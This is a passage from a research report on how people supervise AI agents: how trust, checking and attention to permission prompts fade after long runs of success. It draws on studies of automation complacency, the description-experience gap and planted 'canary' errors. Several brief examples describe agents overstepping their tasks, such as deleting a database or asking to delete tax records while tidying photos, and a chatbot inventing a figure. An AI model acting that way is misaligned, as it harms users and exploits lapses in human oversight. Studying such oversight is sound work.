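The closest evidence on AI concerns errors in general, not near misses, and not all of it suggests that people are reassured. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) found that people trusted an automated vehicle significantly less after a scenario with errors than after a flawless one. The researchers also varied how risky the technology seemed beforehand, which affected trust at first but had no significant direct effect once people had experienced the driving.

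This seems to conflict with Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people rate a near miss like a success, possibly because the passengers experienced the machine's errors directly, whereas the people rating a project manager read about a mission and how it ended. A user who watches an agent delete the wrong folder may react like the passengers, and one who reads in a summary that all is well may react like the raters. The driving study did not test this, and the ride was too short to show how long the loss of trust would last.

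People may trust AI less after an error without using it less. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that errors, even consequential ones, did not significantly change use among people who felt that AI had expanded what they could do. One participant, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. Another used chatbots for translation in her legal practice, although she found it hard to tell their wrong answers from right ones.

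Many of these participants thought AI was worth using despite its unreliability. One said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." This fits neither reaction described in near-miss research, because the error was no surprise and so gave little cause for alarm or relief. A user with that attitude might check everything or might have given up checking.

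## What does long experience of rare failures teach?

People in the near-miss experiments encountered a single alarming event, whereas agent users mostly experience a long run of successful tasks, with occasional failures or none.

### What one user's record can show

Suppose an agent does something unwanted in 1 task in 100, independently each time. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* tasks is 0.99ⁿ. After 50 tasks, 60.5% of users have seen no failure, and after 200 tasks 13.4% still haven't. If one failure in ten does lasting harm, 82% of users get through 200 tasks without lasting harm.

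A record without failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Even if the agent failed in 5.8% of tasks, nearly six times its real rate, one user in twenty would see no failure in the first 50 tasks.

Short records also tend to understate how often rare events happen. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source where an event has a 1 in 10 chance. About 285 of them see it twice, which matches the odds, while 392 see it less often and 323 see it more often. The imbalance is greater for rarer events. Of the agent users with 50 tasks, 60.5% see no failures, so their records understate the risk. The rest see a failure rate of 2% or more, which is at least double the true rate.

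### Risks people read about and risks they live through

Psychologists distinguish decisions from description, in which people read the possible outcomes and their odds, from decisions from experience, in which they learn only by trying the options. Barron and Erev (2003) studied the second kind by having people choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons, with the payoff appearing after each press. In one problem, pressing the first button always lost 3 points, while pressing the second lost 32 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The second button was slightly worse on average, yet people pressed it 60% of the time (Blavatskyy, 2003, *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*).

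Hertwig and colleagues then compared the two kinds of decision directly, with 100 students in Haifa. Half read the odds, while the other half pressed the buttons as often as they liked with nothing at stake and then made one choice for real money, at 2 cents a point.

| The choice | Better option on average | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 at 80%, or win 3 for sure | Win 4 | 36% | 88% |
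| Win 4 at 20%, or win 3 at 25% | Win 4 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or lose 32 at 10% | Lose 3 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure, or lose 4 at 80% | Lose 3 | 28% | 56% |
| Win 32 at 10%, or win 3 for sure | Win 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 32 at 2.5%, or win 3 at 25% | Win 32 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the second problem. People who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its odds warranted, while people who read the odds chose as if it mattered more. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

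The third problem is the most similar to checking an agent's work, where the user accepts a small, certain loss to avoid a rare, large one. Most readers accepted the small loss, and most samplers did not.

One reason is that the samplers stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the third problem, all 12 people who had seen the large loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. The samplers also seemed to give more weight to their later draws. The second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

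Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that the samplers had different information, not a different way of thinking about risk. Prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar obtained the original data and applied the theory to the frequencies that each person had actually seen. It then fitted most of their choices, about as well as it fitted the readers' choices. In Fox and Hadar's own replication, 46 students recalled the frequencies they had seen accurately. Someone who never drew the 32-point loss was therefore unaware of it rather than neglecting it.

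How to help agent users depends on which side of this dispute is right. Publishing an agent's failure rate should make people's choices more sensible if they merely lack information. But if experience also changes how much weight they give to odds they already know, the published rate may influence them less as they see more tasks finish without a failure.

Later research partly supports both explanations. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in sampling experiments. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but a gap remained when sampling error had practically disappeared. The size of the gap depended heavily on the structure of the problem, and the evidence that people weighted probabilities differently came from choices between a risky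 option and a safe one. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) also found a gap when people had sampled the full set of outcomes.

### Warnings that arrive after safe experience

A user may work with an agent for months before reading about a deleted database. *The effect of safe experience on a warning's impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested a similar order of events with 62 people who made 100 choices each. Each choice was between a safe button that always paid 10 cents and a risky one that paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some participants read a warning of these odds before they started. The rest read it after 50 choices, along with a note that the odds had applied all along.

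By the second half, both groups had received the same warning and made 50 choices, so a learner who weighed all evidence equally would have behaved the same in either group. Yet among the 58 people who never suffered the loss, those warned late chose the risky button 19% more often. The difference was only marginally significant in this first experiment, but the effect was robust across the series of five. The risky button paid slightly more on average, so choosing it was not a mistake. The experiments show that the same warning has less influence on people who have already taken the risk without suffering the loss.

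Erev's review *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* concludes that people are at first oversensitive to a rare outcome they have read about, but that feedback then leads most of them to act as if "it won't happen to me." Something similar may happen with agents, since surveyed users rated the failures they had experienced as less severe. A later section examines this result.

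### Checks that rarely pay off

Roth, Wänke and Erev studied checking itself in *Click Or Skip*. In their first experiment, 48 people accepted a product 100 times, and each time they could first click a button to check it. Without a check, they gained 2 points nine times in ten and lost 11 points otherwise. Each check deducted 1 point but cancelled the 11-point loss. Checking every time earned an average of 0.8 points per trial, compared with 0.7 for never checking.

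On the first trial, 71% of people checked. By the third trial only 23% did, and the average over all 100 trials was 41%. Checking took no extra clicks, and after every trial the screen showed what both choices would have paid. This feedback was enough for people to see that checking was worthwhile on average, but nine times out of ten it also showed that skipping the check would have paid more.

Roth and colleagues explain this with a model in which people think back over a few earlier trials and pick whatever did best in them. Someone who recalls five trials has a 59% chance of recalling none with the large loss. Blavatskyy's simpler rule for the Barron and Erev experiments is that people prefer the option that gives the better result more often, regardless of how much better it is. In the problems he reviewed, the rule correctly predicted the majority choice whenever it favoured one option.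 A user who follows either rule would usually stop reading an agent's commands, because skipping them saves time on nearly every task.

Roth and colleagues found that raising the share of checks that prove worthwhile can increase checking far more than making each check less burdensome. But checking had only a small advantage in their experiment, and users who could lose a year's work might be slower to stop checking.

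### The hot stove effect

Bad luck can instead make users more cautious. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so they stop collecting evidence about the things they avoid. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, even a cold one. The effect can make people look averse to anything risky or new, even if they did not start out that way.

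As a result, people are more likely to correct an overly good impression than an overly bad one. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of a diner who has one bad meal at a good restaurant, doesn't go back, and so never discovers the error. If the diner had instead had one lucky meal at a poor restaurant, they would have returned and found out.

Carla and David are two invented users whose agent fails in 1 task in 100. Both begin by guessing that it fails in 1 task in 20. They update this guess with the Beta calculation from the previous section, starting from Beta(1, 19), and each will stop using the agent if their estimate of its failure rate rises above 8%.

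| | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | Task 3 | Task 103 |
| Estimated failure rate just before it | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Estimated failure rate just after it | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| What the user does | Stops | Carries on |

Carla's estimate stays at 8.7%, almost nine times the true rate, because she never gives the agent another task. If she had carried on to task 103 without a second failure, her estimate would have equalled David's. About 4% of users have a failure within their first four tasks, which is early enough to make them quit under this rule.

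Using the agent less reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that the bias remains when people choose a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it, and that most learners who update by Bayes' rule also end up underestimating an option's value. Carla would need another 77 clean tasks to bring her estimate down to 2%. That would take about eight weeks at ten tasks a week, but more than six years at one task a month, and by then the agent she feared would no longer be in use.

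It is not obvious whether the hot stove effect or the neglect of rare events is stronger. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, points out that they make opposite predictions when someone chooses between a sure 3 points and an 80% chance of 4. People who neglect the rare outcome, winning nothing, should favour the gamble, but the hot stove effect leads people to avoid the gamble after it goes badly. Barron and Erev's participants took the gamble 63% of the time. When Fujikawa repeated the problem with 42 students in Kyoto, the rate was 48%, which he interprets as the two effects roughly cancelling out.

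The students varied widely around this average. Three took the gamble on more than 97% of the 400 trials. Five others each took it between one and seven times. That would be expected if they stopped after a bad draw, but the published figures don't show what they drew. Two never took it, so a bad draw can't explain their choice.

What people learn depends heavily on the feedback they get. Fujikawa notes that the clearest evidence of people neglecting rare events comes from experiments that show them what the other option would have paid, or let them sample freely, either of which prevents the hot stove effect. If Carla stops using an agent, nobody shows her the tasks it would have done well. Similarly, skipping a check doesn't show a user what it would have caught.

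Users who forgive a mishap keep collecting evidence, most of it reassuring, so the hot stove effect mainly concerns those who leave. Surveys of current users may therefore overrepresent people whose early tasks went well. The effect can also apply to one kind of task while the user continues with others. Grigorev no longer lets agents execute Terraform commands, so he won't learn at first hand whether newer agents would handle them safely. His restriction is probably still worthwhile, because years of student work are at stake.

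### How long precautions last

People can stop taking a precaution even after paying for it. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel chose a more expensive radio with a front panel that drivers could remove to deter thieves. Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006) reported that after two weeks most of them had stopped removing it. They had bought the radio with theft in mind, but they then had to decide whether to remove the panel each time they parked, and leaving it in place would almost always have been harmless.

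Flood insurance shows a slower decline. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) used records of US policies to follow communities before and after large floods. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and stood 9% above its earlier level the year after. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014) also found a rise after floods in Georgia that quickly faded.

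The price of insurance had not changed and, as far as Gallagher could tell, neither had the danger. Most communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood added little information. A homeowner who used the whole record would barely have reacted to the new flood, and would have had no reason to drop the insurance later. Gallagher concludes that people give too much weight to recent floods because they forget older ones or, if they are newcomers, never knew of them. The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Insurance take-up fell back faster in growing communities, but counties with more people moving in did not differ significantly from the rest.

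Insurance purchases rose and fell in the same way after a second flood hit a community, so residents had not learned a lasting lesson from the first. Purchases also rose in communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with its victims, by about a third as much. The response was similar whether a flood cost little or a lot per resident. But every flood in the data was serious enough for the president to declare a disaster, so this similarity doesn't show that a small agent mishap would alarm users as much as a large one.

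One plausible reason the radio owners gave up in weeks and the homeowners in years is that a driver decides about the panel several times a day, while a homeowner renews a policy once a year. If this is right, an agent user who resolves after a mishap to read every command will lapse much sooner than one who removes the agent's access to the live database, since that restriction stays in place until somebody lifts it. Gallagher similarly proposes automatic renewal or multi-year contracts to keep flood insurance at the higher level it reaches after a disaster.

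### Does easy undo lead to more risk?

Undo features, backups and rollbacks limit the harm from many agent mistakes. According to the theory of risk compensation, people respond to such protection by taking more risks, because carelessness now has milder consequences for them. In the strongest form of the theory, this extra risk-taking cancels out the benefit of the protection.

An undo feature can reduce expected losses even if it makes users less careful, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something in 1 task in 100, half of these deletions are permanent, and each permanent deletion destroys 10 hours of work. The expected loss is 3 minutes per task. An undo feature that reverses all but 1 in 20 wrong deletions cuts this to 18 seconds. If users then check less and wrong deletions double, the expected loss rises to 36 seconds. Wrong deletions would have to increase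 tenfold to cancel the benefit.

The margin is smaller if carelessness spreads to actions that undo doesn't cover. Suppose the agent also sends a damaging message in 1 task in 1,000, and each one takes 10 hours to put right. The total expected loss per task is then 3 minutes 36 seconds without undo and 54 seconds with it. A fourfold rise in both kinds of mistake would now cancel the benefit of undo.

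There is some evidence that drivers compensate for wearing seat belts by driving less carefully. In ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, the psychologist Scott Geller describes a go-kart experiment. People who drove first without a belt and then with one felt safer and drove faster than people who wore a belt throughout. Those who took their belts off felt less safe but did not slow down. In a Dutch follow-up on real roads, people who did not usually wear seat belts drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later when they buckled up at the experimenter's request.

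These experiments measured driving style, but if bolder driving fully cancelled the protection of seat belts, the effect would have to show up in traffic deaths. *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior* (Schneier on Security, 2008) quotes the abstract of a study of American seat-belt laws. The study found that belt use reduced traffic deaths overall, and it found no significant support for compensating behaviour. Both sets of findings can be true if belted drivers become a little bolder but lose only part of the protection as a result.

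Undo might lead to stronger compensation than seat belts do, because few drivers ever see a belt save them, while agent users can watch undo work again and again. With the figures above, after 200 tasks about 77% of users have had at least one wrong deletion and recovered every time. Another 13% have had no wrong deletion, and about 10% have lost something for good. Most users' own experience would therefore suggest that undo always works.

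Users may extend their trust in undo to emails, payments and passwords, which it doesn't cover, but it isn't known whether they do. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned agent users to work with or without undo, then measured how closely they checked the agent's work and how much access they granted. Lemkin gave agents more to do after Replit's rollback had worked, but the product had also improved by then and he had already spent months on it, so his case can't settle the question.

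## How long do people check more closely after a failure?

A user who has just caught an agent's mistake will probably check its next piece of work more closely. It is less clear how long that lasts. Psychologists have mostly studied the question with people who supervise machines, such as pilots and process operators, but in 2026 researchers in Singapore and at MIT tested it with a coding agent.

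### Why checking wears off

People who supervise a mostly reliable machine tend to check it less and less. Researchers call this automation complacency when people check less than the machine's reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when the automated task competes with other tasks for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. Agent users are often in this position, because they hand over tasks in large part so they can do something else.

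Parasuraman and Manzey explain the decline as a feedback loop. A busy operator gives the automation slightly less attention than before. The automation usually works, so nothing bad follows, and the operator learns that less attention was enough. Attention keeps dropping little by little until a failure has consequences that the operator notices. Trust then falls and checking rises again.

But operators who check less also notice fewer failures. Suppose an agent makes a hidden mistake in 1 task in 100, and close reading always reveals it. A user who reads every task finds a mistake about once in 100 tasks, while a user who reads one task in ten finds one about once in 1,000. To the second user, the agent looks ten times as reliable as it is, so they rarely get a reason to be more careful. Only mistakes that are obvious without checking, such as a missing database, give users a reason to check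 more however little they read.

### Failures that left no trace

The classic experiments on complacency used a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports tests of 40 people in two experiments. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe the main experiment, which had 24 adults.

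Each participant used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of the tanks at a set level, while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted. When the software missed a drifting gauge, the participant was supposed to notice and press a key within ten seconds. Participants knew that the software was not fully reliable and that they were responsible for catching its misses.

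For half the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 of every 16 for the others. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes, but the group with changing reliability did better in every later block. They were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while the group with constant reliability caught about a third.

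The number of failures made little difference. Among people with constant reliability, those whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than those whose software missed two, possibly because nothing alerted them to a miss afterwards. The green "OK" light stayed on, and the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so people who overlooked a miss never learned of it, much like agent users who don't notice a corrupted file. Parasuraman and colleagues instead proposed that people form a fixed view of a device early on and stop revising it if its behaviour never changes.

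In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped working altogether. Nobody announced the breakdown, so the people used to constant reliability had to discover it from the gauges they had been neglecting. Their performance improved but stayed below the others'.

People could read the gauges but missed failures because their attention was divided. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not reliability varied. An agent user who only watches the agent might also catch most of its mistakes, but would save little time by using it.

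### Trainees who had already met failures

Trainers can tell operators that a machine may fail or let them experience a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested both approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for ignoring instructions. The students supervised the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair.

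All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of training, half of them also encountered two faults for which the aid raised no alarm. The experimenter reviewed their records with them every 20 minutes to make sure they knew about both faults.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, but students who had experienced failures still looked up more information in quiet periods than students who had only heard about them, about 19 items a minute compared with 14. The gap did not shrink over the nine faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth fault, and 80% of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them.

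The aid missed another fault three faults later. This time 22% of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked it, about the same share as in the trained group. Experiencing one real failure seems to have made them check more closely, which the warning had not done, and the effect lasted through the two correct alarms in between. In the trained group, it had lasted through nine correct alarms, or roughly an hour of work.

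However, students who had experienced missed alarms in training learned only to look for faults when the aid was silent, not to doubt its diagnosis when it gave one. On the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of all the students carried out the wrong repair. Those who had experienced missed alarms did no better than the rest.

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse in an earlier experiment. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses from the aid checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that wrong diagnoses might occur. But exploratory analysis suggested that they did not monitor more closely when the aid reported nothing. Bahner and colleagues conclude that trainees need to experience failures of each of the aid's main functions.

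Over the first nine faults, the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked up an average of 89% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Yet one in five of those who carried out the wrong repair had looked up all the information they needed to tell that it was wrong.

If agent users learn in the same way, a deleted folder will make Ana more careful about deletions, possibly for a long time, but it won't make her read the agent's emails before they go out. Her caution would help if agents repeated their mistakes, but an agent that can do many things can also go wrong in ways its user has not seen.

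### Six tasks with a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking its work at first and then relying on it: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". It was unclear from the interviews whether this renewed care lasted beyond the failure itself.

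The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of whom had intermediate Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function for them. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They could submit the code only after it passed an automatic check, which they knew covered only basic functionality.

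Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. In another, its code had an obvious fault, such as returning an empty list, so the check failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The remaining task had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The order of the three varied between people but was the same in both of a person's rounds. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

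One task was to calculate each club member's total from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. In the silent version, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the total should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied by task. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling error that merged back-to-back classes into one.

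More skilled programmers also fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at checking it.

### One correct task later

Seeing the agent fail did not make participants better overall at catching silent defects later in the round. They caught 39% of those before the visible failure and 40% of those after it. Dissanayake and colleagues then divided the later defects by whether a correct task had come between the visible failure and the defect.

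| Position of the silent defect in the round | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 18 | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Immediately after the visible failure | 12 | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After the visible failure, with one correct task in between | 6 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

People may pay closer attention after a failure and then less after one success. The researchers tested whether the gap between 50% and 9% could be due to chance by reassigning the 18 people to the two groups in every possible way. A difference this large arose in only about 5% of the reassignments. The gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each task.

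The researchers rightly call the result only suggestive. The 9% comes from six people who did two tasks each, with one result missing. None of them were among the 12 people in the other group. The statistical analysis adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks but not for people's skill, so a few weak programmers among the six could account for much of the gap.

The published counts also don't quite match the reported 40%. Twelve of 24 and one of 11 add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, and 40% would require 14. If the extra catch belongs to the group of 11, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

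A more basic problem is that 9% is too low to be explained by people merely ceasing to be extra careful after a correct task. That should have returned them to catching about 39%, the rate before the failure. To fall to 9%, they would have had to become less careful than people who had not yet seen a failure in that round. Perhaps a correct result after a failure feels like proof that the problem has been dealt with, but it is at least as plausible that the group of six was unusual.

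The 39% figure is not a clean baseline because half of those tasks came in the second round, after everyone had seen the agent fail once and had received their first-round results. A cleaner design would include people who never encountered a visible failure, and would randomly vary how many correct tasks followed a failure for everyone else.

The experiment therefore makes it plausible that closer checking can fade within a few minutes, but it cannot show how quickly it usually does. The spacecraft trainees stayed alert for much longer. Their lesson may have been easier to apply, because after a missed alarm they knew to watch the gauges themselves. A user who sees a function return an empty list has reason to distrust the agent's next piece of code, but wouldn't know from that failure to test refunds.

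### A better second round

Participants improved considerably between the rounds, from fixing 28% of silent defects to fixing 51%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got.

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
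| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

People were no more likely to check in the second round, but they were better at recognizing and fixing defects. In the first round, four of the 15 people whose checks produced evidence of a defect did not see what it meant, compared with one of 20 in the second. After adjustment for the task, the improvements in recognizing and fixing defects were statistically significant, but the changes in how often people checked and produced such evidence were not.

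Participants may have improved because they saw their results between rounds. One participant, who had failed a task without knowing it, said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions," and went on to check more thoroughly. Practice could also explain the improvement, since by the second round everyone had used the interface for three tasks and had a better idea of what such code tends to get wrong. The experiment cannot separate these effects because every participant received both the practice and the results. Separating them would require a group that went on to the second round without seeing any results.

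Agent users get plenty of practice but rarely learn what they missed. If practice caused the improvement, ordinary use should make them better at checking, but if the results caused it, most will not improve unless someone tells them about their missed errors. The remark about a trap also suggests a third explanation, that participants had worked out what the experiment was testing, whereas people doing their own work have no reason to expect a trap.

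The six people who had a correct task between the visible failure and the silent defect barely improved. They caught one defect in total, so they caught at most one of their five in the second round, while everyone else caught at least 17 of 30. Either the intervening success also undid the effect of seeing their results, or these six were weaker at finding defects.

### Feeling careful and being careful

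Participants were usually confident in their work whether or not it was correct. They failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly after participants saw their results, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

Participants did more than the required test in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, so this was not because they had skipped checking. But in 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own code. These checks could make participants feel more certain but were unlikely to expose the defect. In this report's terms, participants did a lot of checking but showed much less vigilance.

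People were somewhat better at judging how thorough they had been. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. But participants who gave higher ratings in general were not more thorough than others. Users might therefore notice when they have checked less than usual, but comparing different users' ratings in a survey would reveal little about who checks well.

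The researchers also looked for signs that a participant was checking well. Heart rate, breathing and eye movements were not reliable signs. Participants who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those who did not fix it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the fix itself. A user who looks idle may be checking more closely than one who keeps sending the agent messages.

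### Drivers over several weeks

Laboratory sessions last a few hours at most, but studies of drivers cover longer periods. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues followed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers. Half drove a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The other half drove a Volvo that could also stay in its lane, but the driver still had to watch the road.

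At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much the same with or without the lane-keeping system. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using it, such as handling a phone. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance.

The trial had only ten drivers per car. It shows how attention can decline over weeks of mostly uneventful use, but because it staged no failures, it doesn't show how long a scare would restore attention. It also measured what drivers did with their hands and eyes, not whether they would have noticed a hazard.

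A later study by the Institute, published in 2024, shows why that distinction matters. It followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and received more than 3,800 reminders to pay attention. They typically responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel, and over the weeks they became better at keeping the warnings from escalating. But some had learned to fit other activities in between the reminders, so reliable responses showed little about how well the drivers were watching the road.

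### Planting errors on purpose

A more direct way to measure vigilance is to give people a mistake to find. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes that organizations insert known errors, called canaries, into an agent's output and record whether the reviewer notices them. It cites research from airport security, where software adds images of weapons to luggage X-rays to see whether screeners spot them. If a reviewer misses a canary, the organization could give them a break, different work or more training.

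Planted errors might renew vigilance as well as measure it. They would break the feedback loop by turning some unchecked successes into noticed failures, provided that reviewers learned about the errors they missed. They would also reward checking more often, and Roth and colleagues found that this can strongly increase checking. If an agent makes a real mistake in 1 task in 100 and its owner plants an error in 5 of the other 99, a reviewer who reads everything closely will find an error in 6 tasks in 100 instead of 1.

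Mitchell and colleagues propose this method but do not test it on agent users. The closest support comes from the spacecraft trainees, who stayed alert after facing staged failures and being told which ones they had missed. The same experiment suggests that if planted errors are all of one kind, reviewers may learn to find that kind and overlook the rest.

Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how much time a missed mistake wastes. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer gets five planted errors per 100 tasks and spends five minutes finding and dismissing each, or 25 minutes in total. Suppose too that the planted errors raise the share of real mistakes caught from 40% to 70%. With one real mistake per 100 tasks, the reviewer catches an extra 0.3 mistakes on average. If a missed mistake wastes ten hours, this saves three hours and is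 clearly worthwhile, but if it wastes one hour, this saves only 18 minutes, less than the planted errors took. Reading more closely would take further time in both cases.

A few planted errors also measure an individual's vigilance poorly. If a company retrains anyone who finds five or fewer of ten planted errors, someone who catches 70% of errors in the long run would have a 15% chance of being sent for retraining, and someone who catches only 40% would have a 17% chance of avoiding it. Planting more errors would make the test more accurate but take more of everyone's time.

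Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of supporting them. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Reviewers whose pay depends on catching canaries might learn what planted errors look like and stop reading the rest. Somebody also has to remove every canary that a reviewer misses. A planted error is easy to remove from a draft, but one in a command that the agent then runs could do the damage that the exercise is meant to prevent.

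Measuring how long people spend on each review would avoid that danger. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This is easier to do but harder to interpret, because reviewers may also speed up as they gain experience or as the agent improves.

An older remedy is to have the person do the task themselves from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the benefit as an established finding and reproduces it in a computer model. Someone who uses an agent could do every tenth task of a certain kind unaided. They would stay familiar with what a correct result looks like, but would lose a tenth of the time the agent was supposed to save.

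## What do repeated approval requests do to attention?

A permission prompt gives the user a chance to stop a mishap before it happens. A busy agent may ask dozens of times a day, and nearly all of its requests are harmless, so users tend to give each new one less attention. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a signal that recurs without consequence.

Users can get used to clicking "yes" even if their agent has never made a mistake. This habituation differs from accepting overreach, although both leave the same approval in the log. Suppose Ana asks an agent to tidy her photographs, and it also requests permission to delete her old tax records. If she approves, she may have clicked without reading, read the command without realizing what it would delete, or understood it and not minded. She has accepted overreach only in the last case. If she clicked without reading,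 she may be furious when she finds out, but by then she has missed her chance to refuse.

### Warnings in web browsers

People heed many browser security warnings, although security specialists used to assume that most people ignore them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing. Depending on the browser, users clicked past 7% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and about phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords. For warnings about faulty security certificates, which are supposed to prove a site's identity, the rate was 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome, the only case where users clicked past most of the warnings.

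Chrome users were most likely to click past the certificate warning they saw most often. An unrecognized certificate issuer caused 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users clicked past 82% of those. Expired certificates caused 18%, and users clicked past 57%. About half of the clicks past the issuer warning came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue. However, the two errors also differ in kind, and an expired certificate may surprise users more because the site used to work.

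Part of the gap between the browsers may come from how often they showed warnings rather than from users' attention. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox would show that person two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90%. Click-through rates therefore depend on how often the software asks as well as on how careful people are, and the same is true of approval rates for agents.

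### Three weeks of app warnings

In the first experiment of *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues showed 15 people security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. The average number of points where their eyes stopped on each image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

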